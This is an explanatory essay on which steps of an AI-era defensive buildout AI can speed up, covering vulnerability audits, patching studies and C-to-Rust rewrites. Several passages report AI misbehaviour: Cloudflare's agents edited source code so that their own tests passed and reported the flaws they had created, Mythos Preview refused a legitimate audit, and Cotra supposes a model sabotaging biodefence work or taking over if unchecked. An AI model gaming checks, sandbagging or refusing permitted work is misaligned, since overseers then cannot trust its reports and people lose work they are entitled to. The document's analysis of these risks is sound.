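# Which Steps of a Defensive Buildout AI Can Shorten, and Which It Cannot

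## What a defensive buildout is and how its slowest steps set its length

A defensive buildout is the work of making the world's systems hard for hostile or uncontrolled AI agents to attack. Much of it is ordinary work done by engineers who find and repair software flaws, utilities that replace old equipment, and health agencies that stockpile protective masks and set up monitoring for new diseases. Defenders need to finish enough of it before attackers have AI as strong as their own, or before rogue agents (AI systems that pursue their own goals outside human control) are at large. AI already does some of this work very quickly. Other parts are limited by the pace of factories, regulators and patients, and these largely determine how long the buildout takes.

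In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that such preparation could succeed even against AI far more capable than people. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in most fields, to come first as a wide range of services that translate, prove theorems, design machines and develop further services. Many writers on AI risk had instead pictured a single agent with aims of its own. Dangerous agents might still appear later, but in a world that already had AI of similar strength. A well-prepared world, Drexler wrote, "need not be vulnerable to subsequent takeover by superintelligent agents."

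Drexler's argument relies on a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which an agent has a "superpower" only if its ability in some field substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent that is brilliant at breaking into computers therefore has no superpower if equally brilliant systems have already found and fixed the security flaws in the world's software. To put such defences in place, Drexler proposes that AI "red teams" invent attacks and "blue teams" design defences against them, in simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. Defenders would then deploy the designs that survive, ahead of any threat and with resources to spare, and monitor what untrustworthy actors could physically do.

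Drexler gives no estimate of how long all of this would take. His conditions are "suitable preparation", "unopposed preparation" and "anticipatory deployment". He calls his account an abstract sketch and sets aside what people would perceive, prefer and actually do, which causes much of the delay in real projects. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler assumes that somebody will eventually build a self-improving general agent, and hopes that a robust ecosystem of AI services will be active by then, with anomaly detectors to notice the agent and planners to work out how to get rid of it. The approach offers no protection if the agent comes first, or if the services exist but nobody has yet installed what they produced.

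### Required and available head start

Defenders are ready in time only if the head start they require is no longer than the one available. The required head start is the time they need between gaining strong AI help and having enough defences in place. The available head start is the time they have between gaining that help and the point when AI of similar strength is out of control or attackers have it. If defenders need eighteen months but have only twelve, their defences will be six months late.

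Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, created a head start on purpose in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and it held the model back from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. "A head start" is the company's own phrase for this, on the page Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. The announcement also contains a rough guess at both quantities. Defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while the abilities of leading models would probably advance substantially within months and would before long spread to other actors. (Anthropic sells the models that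 defenders would use, so it has an interest in this picture. That does not make the picture wrong.)

When Anthropic later expanded the project, it added that this would not be the last such challenge, because future models will cross further thresholds in fields that help both attackers and defenders. Each threshold therefore brings its own pair of head starts, and defenders also have to finish any work left over from the previous one.

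*Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the think tank IFP, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". It is the time between early evidence of a capability in a laboratory's newest models and the capability's wide availability, during which society can build tools, infrastructure and policy. Evidence that a model could help make biological weapons, for instance, might trigger a build-up of protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that society should use such a window to shift AI labour from improving AI to protective work. Her plan assumes a window of at least six months or a year. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, nobody would have time to carry it out.

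### One flaw, from discovery to a repaired machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Finding one used to be the slow part. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic reported both flaws to the maintainers, the people who are responsible for an open-source project and decide which changes enter it. The maintainers have since issued patches, which are software changes that remove the flaws.

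A third case is a flaw in wolfSSL, a small software library that encrypts connections for routers, household gadgets and other embedded devices. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) is a log of how the flaw was handled. Its first entry, for discovery or logging, is dated 29 March 2026. The report went to the maintainer on 7 May, and the maintainer acknowledged it and released a patch the same day. The details became public on 20 May.

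The first and last entries are 52 days apart. Of those days, 39 passed before anyone sent the report, and the maintainer needed less than one. Someone normally has to triage a flaw before reporting it, checking whether it is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. An AI that wrote patches instantly would have saved at most a day here.

Releasing a patch does not by itself repair any machines. A different wolfSSL flaw, CVE-2026-5194, better illustrates the remaining steps. It lets an attacker with forged certificates pose as a trusted party. wolfSSL released the fix on 8 April 2026, but many users get the library through a Linux distribution, a device maker's firmware or a development kit, and BeyondMachines, a security news site, tells administrators of such systems to consult those suppliers. The fix therefore has to pass from wolfSSL to a packager or manufacturer and then to the device's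 owner, and somebody has to install it. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* warns that many older routers and appliances might never get an update because their makers no longer support them. Such a device could stay unrepaired indefinitely, so its owner has to replace it or use a compensating control, a measure that protects a flawed system without repairing it, such as cutting the device off from the network.

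### The arithmetic of slow steps

The computer architect Gene Amdahl set out the relevant arithmetic in 1967, for the case of engineers who speed up one part of a computer's work and leave the rest alone. It carries over to projects. Let p be the share of the total time that goes to work AI can speed up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds that work up. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

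S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, and it stays the same whatever the value of s. If an imaginary buildout takes 36 months, its steps run one after another, and AI can speed up 24 months of the work, then p is two thirds.

| Speed-up of the AI-assisted work (s) | AI-assisted work | Everything else | Total | Overall speed-up (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
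| None | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 1 |
| Tenfold | 2.4 months | 12 months | 14.4 months | 2.5 |
| Hundredfold | 0.24 months | 12 months | 12.24 months | 2.94 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 3 |

The 12 months in the last row are the residual time, which is how long the project would still take if AI did all the work it can do instantly. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI partly by its speed, roughly 10 to 100 times that of a human. In the example, going from 10 to 100 times human speed brings the end date forward by about two months, and going from 100 times to infinitely fast saves another week. A reform that cut three months from the slow steps would save more time than both speedups combined, and would save as much even with mediocre AI.

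The first tenfold speed-up removes 21.6 months, so the formula gives no reason to dismiss AI help. But the bottleneck, the step that currently limits how fast the whole buildout can go, soon shifts to another step, as the slow steps grow from a third of the schedule to five sixths.

The value of s also depends on how much AI labour defenders get. Cotra guesses that if the AI companies' safety plans fail, it would be because the companies never switch their AI labour to safety work. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put only 100 of them on safety, because competitors put it under pressure to use the rest on the next model. So even if a model could speed up defensive work a hundredfold, the work on a hospital's software might speed up very little.

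Drexler has since drawn a more optimistic conclusion from similar numbers. In *The Bypass Principle*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he writes that a production system open to 90% automation could multiply human effort about tenfold, and that dwelling on the other 10% distracts from how disruptive this would be. Amdahl's formula also gives a factor of ten when p is 0.9 and s grows without limit. But this is a gain in output per worker, which may not shorten a programme by the same factor. If the last tenth of a ten-year programme consists of human labour, adding people may shorten it, but a one-year safety trial would still take a year.

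However, as the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988, people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. With a tenfold speed-up, defenders could do 240 months' worth of work in the example's 24 months of fast work, and audit ten times as much code. Their defences would be much more thorough on the same date.

Real programmes run several strands of work at once. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, then sets the shortest possible duration. Suppose a hospital group has a software strand (three months to audit the code, three to repair it, twelve to test and install the result) and an equipment strand (two months to specify new machines, twenty for the factory to build them, four to fit them). The software strand takes 18 months and the equipment strand 26, so the project takes 26. If AI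 cut the time for auditing and repair to zero, the software strand would take 12 months, but the project would still take 26.

If the factory delivers ten months sooner, the equipment strand drops to 16 months. Without AI, the project would then take 18 months, because the software strand would be the longest. With AI, it takes 16. The AI speed-up, which saved no time under the old factory schedule, now saves two months, so nobody can judge its value without looking at the rest of the plan.

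The hospital group could also order the machines eight months before strong AI becomes available. Only 18 months of the equipment strand would then remain after that point, so the required head start would drop from 26 months to 18 without anyone working faster. This is the case for starting early on long-lead items, which people must order or begin long before they need them because later effort can't speed them up much. Cotra gives stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as a prime example, and suggests that people specialise now in the work that AI will be worst at later. There is a case for waiting on work that AI is about to make much cheaper. Fist and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be horrifically expensive at that time to prove mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure, and that it made more sense to watch for when AI lowers the cost.

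Where work piles up in front of a person or an office, the wait for a new item is roughly the backlog divided by the completion rate. A team that has 600 reports and clears 50 a month will reach a new one in 12 months. If AI raises the number of incoming reports from 50 a month to 500 and the team works as before, six months later the backlog is 3,300 and the wait is 66 months. Faster discovery has then made the average flaw wait longer for its repair. The example is plausible, since Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws within weeks. The team can partly protect itself by taking the worst flaws first, but it needs a higher completion rate to shorten the queue. At 500 reports a month, it would clear the original 600 in five or six weeks. More reviewers or better tools can raise the completion rate, whereas adding doctors to a vaccine trial does not make the participants'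 immune systems respond sooner.

### Which steps AI can shorten

This arithmetic takes p as given, but people disagree about its value. Fist and colleagues' rule of thumb is that AI can dramatically speed up work in a field if much of the field's knowledge exists in a form AI can process, and if people can quickly verify solutions and put new capabilities to use. Programming mostly meets these conditions, but particle physics does not, because its data come from slow and expensive experiments. For a single step in a buildout, it helps to ask more specific questions.

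Cotra expects AI to be strongest where people can tell quickly whether a step has succeeded. Code runs or fails within seconds, so developers can train a model on that signal millions of times. With a year-long plan to equip a country with masks, they have to wait a year to learn whether it worked. A model can learn to write a proposal for such a plan that readers like, but rewarding it for a plan that works is much harder.

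Checking is also a matter of trust, because defenders may not know whether the AI that helps them shares their aims. A model that wanted the option of threatening people with a pathogen would have reason to do biodefence work badly. If people check everything the AI produces, the work can go no faster than their checking. If they stop checking, Cotra says, they hand the AI systems the power to take over. Steps with an easy and reliable check avoid this problem, but the others still need human attention even when AI does the work itself in minutes.

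The time AI can save also depends on whether many copies can share the work. Amodei imagines millions of instances of one model, each able to work alone or with the others. A thousand copies can read a thousand files at once, but they cannot run ten experiments at once if each depends on the result of the one before. Some fields may have less of this dependence than expected. Amodei, who used to work in biology, believes that most of the discoveries behind new tools and techniques there are independent of one another, and that more talent could raise their rate tenfold or more. That would give defenders better vaccine designs to choose from, but it would not shorten the trial of each vaccine.

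The last question is whether the step depends on matter, living bodies or somebody's authority. Amodei, who heads Anthropic and is optimistic about AI, applies an idea from economics here. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots don't help. Intelligence is likewise one input among several, and he names five things that limit what more of it can do.

The first limit on what AI can speed up is the pace of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own rate, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to answer. The second is the need for data, because intelligence can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. A disease-monitoring network, for instance, needs readings from ordinary weeks before its operators can recognise an unusual one. Third, some systems are complex or chaotic enough that even very powerful AI could predict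 them only slightly further ahead than people can now. The fourth limit is human constraints, including legal requirements for clinical trials, the habits of the public and the behaviour of governments. The fifth is physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Most of these are limits set by nature. The human constraints are largely rules and habits, which people can change, so a planner should treat the two differently. A single waiting period often contains both. A clinical trial takes months partly because the body takes that long to respond and partly because of paperwork, some of which Amodei considers unnecessary. A simple way to separate them is to estimate how long the trial would take if every approval came on the day someone requested it. That remaining time is the natural limit. The Covid vaccines suggest how much time the human constraints can add. Operation Warp Speed, the US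 government's vaccine programme, combined purchase guarantees and similar market incentives with streamlined regulation, and Fist and colleagues credit it with an approved mRNA vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. The technology was also new, so the rules do not account for the whole difference.

A rule that could be changed saves no time until someone with the power to change it does so, and the delay some rules cause makes people safer. Political decisions can also be slow. In a later essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Not all natural limits are permanent, either. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many obstacles in the long run, for example through laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. But these workarounds can help a buildout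 only if they arrive within the available head start.

Drexler is more confident, arguing in AI Prospects that AI will tend to get around obstacles that look fixed. People will break up jobs so that AI can take the parts it is good at. Agile competitors will replace rigid firms, and designers will use AI to build products that meet regulations from the start, or will move the work to a country with different rules. A later overview, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, says that "Bottlenecks that seem binding will often be broken" and predicts rapid, coordinated deployment of defensive systems on an unprecedented scale.

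This argument works well for new products but less well for defence. A new manufacturer can take an old one's customers, but a buildout has to protect the power grid and hospitals that already exist, and opening a better hospital abroad does not protect patients in the existing ones. Drexler limits the move abroad to tasks that are not closely tied to a place. Defenders can go round a step when some other measure gives the same protection, as when the owner of an abandoned router takes it off the network. How often such substitutes exist has to be assessed separately for each kind of system.

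Even Drexler's late turn to defence depends on analysts who worked out the options before any leader asked for them. Fist and colleagues give a similar example from software. AI may soon be able to rewrite the code inside critical infrastructure, and they predict that slow government procurement will then delay its use. The length of a procurement process is not physically fixed, and officials can start shortening it before the AI is ready.

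## Finding flaws in code and writing patches

AI can now search large amounts of code for flaws quickly. It can also write a patch within minutes, but many patches are wrong, and somebody has to work out which ones. It therefore saves much more time on finding flaws than on fixing them.

### How an AI system audits a codebase

Asking a coding assistant to look for vulnerabilities helps a defender only a little. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for millions of websites, tried this on its own code. Its *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that in a project of a hundred thousand lines, one session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of the places worth checking before the model's working memory fills up. The model may then lose what it found earlier.

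Cloudflare therefore built a harness, ordinary software that hands narrow tasks to many AI agents and stores their results in a database. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the steps. First, a few agents write a document that explains how to build the program, where outside data enters it, and which parts trust which others. From this document they list suspicions to check, each pairing one kind of flaw with one area of the code.

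About fifty agents then work through the list at the same time. Each one compiles small pieces of the program and runs them in isolation to see whether they fail as it predicted. Cloudflare's findings improved most when it gave the agents this ability. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) similarly reports that earlier models, which only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale.

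Next, a separate agent tries to disprove each finding. It cannot report flaws of its own, so it has no incentive to agree. This is needed because a model asked to find flaws will report some even when the code has none. Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their own test succeed, then reported the flaw they had created. Cloudflare's harness now runs every test on the unmodified code and treats a finding without a working test as false. A different model then checks whether the flaw is a duplicate and whether anyone could reach it in the live system.

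Finally, an agent drafts a patch and runs the test again. The test should fail before the patch and pass after it. A person reviews every patch before it enters the code.

For a typical project of about 30,000 lines, the search takes three to four hours and yields about 100 suspected flaws. Narrowing these to 80 distinct ones takes another three hours, and each patch takes about five minutes to draft. The whole run lasts about 14 hours. People then review and release the patches, and the ten or so most serious flaws are gone from Cloudflare's live systems within five days. If the AI's share of the work took no time, removing those ten would still take more than four days.

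The agents also depend on people during the search. When an agent lacks something it needs, such as a particular operating system to test on, it adds a request to a shared wishlist. Cloudflare's agents had made 25,472 such requests across 128 projects by June 2026. The harness can meet some of them, but many wait for an engineer.

### What the audits have found

In May 2026, a month after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

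Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, re-examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in a parallel scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. If the partners' total relies on the model's own ratings, the number of serious flaws may be nearer 6,000 than 10,000.

Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 148 included 22 security fixes from a scan with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox has layers of defence.

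Better models explain only part of the twelvefold rise. Mozilla also credits better techniques, and it built its own harness after Anthropic sent it the first batch of flaws. Both scans also found old mistakes, one of them 20 years old, and fewer of these will remain over time. Mozilla may therefore not sustain its pace of April 2026, when it fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

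We can't tell from these results what share of flaws AI finds, because nobody knows how many there were. That share can be measured in a competition with planted flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, the systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

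Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed how much of this was due to AI. They tested the same software with a fuzzer, a conventional tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. In runs of up to six hours, the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that it had missed, largely because language models could work out what kind of input a piece of code expected. AI therefore accounted for about two fifths of the flaws found. The systems used models from the first half of 2025, so today's should do better.

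The teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per successful task. Proving that a flaw exists or judging someone else's report also counted as a task, so each patched flaw cost more than that. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched, partly because seven teams were doing the same work. DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for using their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

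Public records show a rise too, though a smaller one. Vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat researchers (cited in Greig, *Google*, 2026). The researchers' report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. But disclosures are a poor measure of that pace, because many flaws stay secret until a patch exists and one public entry can cover many flaws. Mozilla, for example, grouped 316 flaws it had found in Firefox 150 into three entries.

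### Writing a patch that works

An agent can usually prove that a flaw exists by making the program fail. Proving that a patch is good is harder, because the patch has to block every way of triggering the flaw without changing anything else the program does, and few test suites cover all of that.

Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a working demonstration of each planted flaw from the DARPA final. The agents produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, but two reviewers checked these by hand and found that 46 (42%) were wrong. Some patches limited a runaway loop without fixing the error that caused it. One stopped a crash in an image library but left wrong colours along the edges of the picture. The agents' work cost $341, and the review took two person-weeks.

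The finalists' own systems varied widely in accuracy. About 84% of the winning team's patches and 79% of the runner-up's were correct, compared with 32% and 23% for two other teams. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several demonstrations of the flaw, run a fuzzer on the patched program, or have a model criticise the draft patch.

The largest recent test is the FLAWED study ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects") by the password-manager company 1Password, described in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The researchers took six serious flaws from widely used software, including Linux and Chrome, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches per flaw. The models worked under three technical set-ups and nine versions of the instructions, some of which deliberately contained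 wrong information about the cause or the repair. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

All six flaws were less than two months old, because the repair of an older flaw may be in a model's training data, which would make the model look more skilled than it is. Keith Hoodlet, one of the original authors, gave this reason in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026).

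Only 26.0% of the patches fully succeeded, meaning they closed all known routes to the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% removed the flaw but altered unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input as well as malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both. The researchers had expected more than 67% to succeed. Of the patches that removed the flaw, over a third were fragile because they blocked the known route to a dangerous piece of code but left the code in place.

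Accurate information helped less than one might hope. With only correct guidance the rate of full success rose to 31%, and with wrong guidance it fell to 15%. (TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gave 65% for correct guidance. 1Password revised its paper in October, and 31% is the figure it now gives.)

The study was designed to be difficult for the models. Every flaw needed changes in several places, whereas many ordinary flaws need only a line or two. Similarly, a security executive quoted by CyberScoop says automation can easily patch some common kinds of flaw, but others can be attacked in several ways and need a person or more context. The models also worked with default settings and cost limits. 1Password acknowledges that these constraints may have limited the models' performance, and suggests testing next whether stronger checking would change the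 result.

More attempts would help only if someone could identify the correct patches. At $2.11 to $2.81 per attempt, ten patches for one flaw cost less than $30. If each had an independent 26% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. (The attempts are not independent, since success rates differed greatly from flaw to flaw.) The defender would still have to find out which of the ten plausible-looking patches, probably two or three, were correct.

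Companies are getting useful patches from AI. Claude Security is an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. Within three weeks of its launch, customers had used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through a volunteer maintainer.

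This doesn't contradict the FLAWED study, because the two figures count different things. 1Password counted every attempt, good or bad. Anthropic counted the flaws that customers had patched, and didn't say how many drafts they discarded or how many patches later proved incomplete. A company could discard three drafts out of four and still patch thousands of flaws. Its engineers also know what its software is supposed to do, which helps them notice when a patch breaks something. Some mistakes still get through. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few went out that fixed the flaw but quietly broke something else.

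### How much faster each task has become

Few organisations have timed the same work with and without AI, so these estimates are rough. For finding flaws, the best evidence is the increase in output. Several Glasswing partners found more than ten times as many flaws, and Mozilla made 14 to 21 times as many security fixes per month. Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks checking 110 patches, or about 44 minutes per patch. The table assumes that a person needs the same time to confirm a reported flaw, and that an engineer needs half a working day to write a patch.

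| Task | Without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 20–30 Firefox fixes a month | 423 in one month | 10–20 times |
| Confirming and sorting 100 reports | 73 hours | 3 hours | About 25 times |
| Drafting one patch | 4 hours | 5 minutes | About 50 times |
| Checking one patch by hand | 44 minutes | 44 minutes | None |
| Obtaining one correct patch | 4 hours 44 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes to 3 hours 9 minutes | 1.5–3.4 times |

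The last row is calculated from the two above it. Drafting and checking one AI patch takes 49 minutes. If 58% of patches are right, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a defender needs 1.7 attempts on average, or 84 minutes. At the FLAWED study's rate of 26%, the defender needs almost four attempts, which take more than three hours. AI therefore makes drafting fifty times as fast, but makes getting a correct patch only 1.5 to 3.4 times as fast.

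The estimate understates the gain from AI because it leaves out automatic tests, which would reject some bad patches before anyone read them, and assumes that engineers get their own patches right the first time, which they often don't. Drafting is already so fast that speeding it up would hardly change the result, but if five-minute drafts were always right, the gain would be almost sixfold. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by running the code instead of reading it, with human experts as the final reviewers. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the repair effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

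### Why a clean audit does not show that code is safe

An audit cannot prove that a program has no flaws left. Cloudflare estimates that a single run of its original audit instructions found only about half the flaws that several runs would find, and that those it found tended to be the simpler ones. The company doesn't claim to know what share of flaws its full harness misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program to compare against, but repeated runs still find new ones.

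Suppose there is a 90% chance that a program contains one serious flaw, and an audit has a 50% chance of finding it. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls only to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 82%

Five clean audits in a row would bring it down to 22%, but only if the audits were independent. Runs of the same model tend to miss the same subtle flaws, so the true figure would be higher. Cloudflare found that different models catch different shares of the flaws, which is a reason to use more than one.

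An empty report can also mean that the audit itself failed. When one of Cloudflare's agents finishes unusually fast and has nothing to follow up, software it relied on has usually crashed. The harness now reruns every agent that finds nothing. Models also sometimes refuse the work. Mythos Preview once declined to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's set-up that left the code the same.

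Even a thorough audit only shows what one generation of models could find. The first scan of Firefox found 22 flaws, and 271 more came to light two versions later. Defenders therefore have to repeat their audits whenever a much stronger model appears or the code changes. Mozilla plans to scan each change as its developers make it, and says it has not yet found all the old flaws.

Some defences work even against flaws that nobody has found. Security researchers had escaped several times from Firefox's sandbox, the sealed-off area where it runs web pages, by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's code. Mozilla locked those objects by default rather than repairing each case separately. It later saw in its logs that AI agents had tried this method many times and failed.

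## Rewriting old software in safer languages

Memory-safe languages rule out a large class of memory errors. Rewriting a program in one removes many flaws at once, including ones nobody has found, while audits and patches remove flaws one at a time. Such rewrites used to be too slow and expensive for most projects. AI has now cut the time needed to write the new code to days for some very large programs. Showing that the new program behaves like the old one takes longer, and is hardest for old software with few tests.

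### Why a change of language removes a whole class of flaws

Much of the world's basic software, from operating systems to aircraft controls, is written in C or C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Programmers must reserve enough space for each piece of data, keep reads and writes inside that space, and release it exactly once. A mistake in any of these steps can let an attacker read or overwrite data.

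*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) describes a C program that copies the user's password into a space for eight characters and keeps a marker in memory that records whether the password was correct. The program never checks the length of the input, so a long one overwrites the marker, and the program accepts a user who doesn't know the password. A patch would add a length check at this spot, but someone would have to find and patch every similar spot in the program separately.

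In Rust, a piece of text is stored with its length, and the program stops if it tries to read or write past the end. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Programmers can suspend some of these rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need when working directly with hardware or C libraries. Outside those blocks, they can't introduce either kind of error by forgetting something.

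Wallach estimates that roughly 70% of reported flaws in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome involve memory errors, and shows case data that Microsoft presented in 2023. Bradley and Sastry use the same figure in *The Great Refactor*, citing a 2020 article by the engineer Alex Gaynor. The estimate describes flaws reported in a few large, closely studied C and C++ programs, and the share could be different in a small library. Removing these flaws would prevent fewer than 70% of break-ins, because many attackers trick a person instead, and others would switch to the flaws that remain.

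A memory-safe program can still have serious flaws. Log4j, the library whose flaw caused a worldwide security emergency in 2021, is written in Java, a memory-safe language. Wallach also mentions a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 that happened because a Rust program stopped when a value it expected was missing.

### From C to Rust in four steps

A translator has to convert the code, get it to compile, restructure how it handles memory, and test that the old and new programs behave alike. Conventional software can do the first two steps. For example, the tool c2rust turns Wallach's three-line greeting program into dozens of lines of Rust that compile. But the core of the Rust code is marked unsafe and handles memory as the C code did, so it is hardly any safer.

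The restructuring is difficult because C allows any number of pointers (stored memory addresses) to refer to the same data. In safe Rust, each piece of data normally has one owner, other parts of the program borrow it under strict rules, and the program releases the memory when the owner no longer exists. C programmers rarely wrote down which part of the program should own each piece of data, so the translator has to work it out from the old code. A wrong choice for one data structure can force changes in every function that uses it.

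DARPA is paying six teams to automate the translation of C code into Rust. The program, *Translating All C to Rust* (TRACTOR), began in June 2025 and aims for code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. One team, led by four universities, received a $5 million award (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory sets the tests.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's entry in the programme as of August 2026. The tool translates C into Rust one function or data structure at a time, beginning with those that depend on no others. For each, conventional software gathers the relevant C code and the Rust written so far, and a language model writes the translation. An instruction at the top of every file makes the compiler reject any unsafe block. If the code fails to compile, the tool prompts the model again. The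 tool can also wrap the new Rust code so that the remaining C code can call it, which lets developers test a half-translated program.

On 80 small C projects from the TRACTOR evaluation, each 150 to 3,000 lines long, the tool with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 75 translations that passed every test when the model had access to test results as it worked, and 73 when it did not.

Intel then tried the tool on about 112,000 lines from libgit2, a library for tracking versions of files, and withheld the tests. The tool translated about 4,600 items at about 55 cents each, or $2,500 in total. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, and its basic help command worked, but other commands crashed immediately. In one place the new code compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, and in another the model had left functions for handling files as empty stand-ins, which still compiled.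 A developer with an AI assistant needed eight hours and $6.50 to get the library's benchmark script running and one important command producing exactly the right output, but this covers only the behaviour they checked.

### Why equal behaviour is hard to show

The simplest way to check a translation is to run the old program's tests on the new one. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, measured how much this can miss. An interpreter is a program that runs code written in another language, often by strangers, so memory errors in it are especially dangerous. The researchers' system, Reboot, first reduces an interpreter to a minimal version that can do little more than print a greeting. It translates this version, then restores features such as loops and error handling a few at a time, testing the whole program at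 each stage.

Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines from C to Rust. Each took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, and people had to step in between one and eleven times, for about five minutes each time. All six translations passed every test Reboot had been given, but only 62% to 92% of new tests. The original tests ran 74% to 88% of the lines of C code, so even fairly thorough tests missed many differences in behavior. The translation did improve security. The researchers put 20 known flaws back into one interpreter before translating it, and the Rust version had none of the memory errors among them.

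More tests help, but testing every input is usually impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Developers therefore feed a sample of inputs to the old and new programs and compare the outputs. If a million inputs drawn at random from normal use give matching results, developers can be 95% confident that the programs differ on fewer than about three in a million such inputs. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day might still give 3,000 wrong answers daily. Attackers also look for unusual inputs, which a sample from normal use rarely contains.

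Someone also has to decide which differences between the old and new programs matter. Wallach's greeting program expects the user to supply a name and may crash without one. A literal translation keeps the crash, while a careful programmer would have the new version print a greeting with no name. Most users would prefer the greeting, but another program may depend on a quirk of the old version. Without a written description of what the software should do, programmers have only the old code to go by, including its mistakes. The TRACTOR tests avoid part of this problem by ignoring cases where the C language leaves the result undefined.

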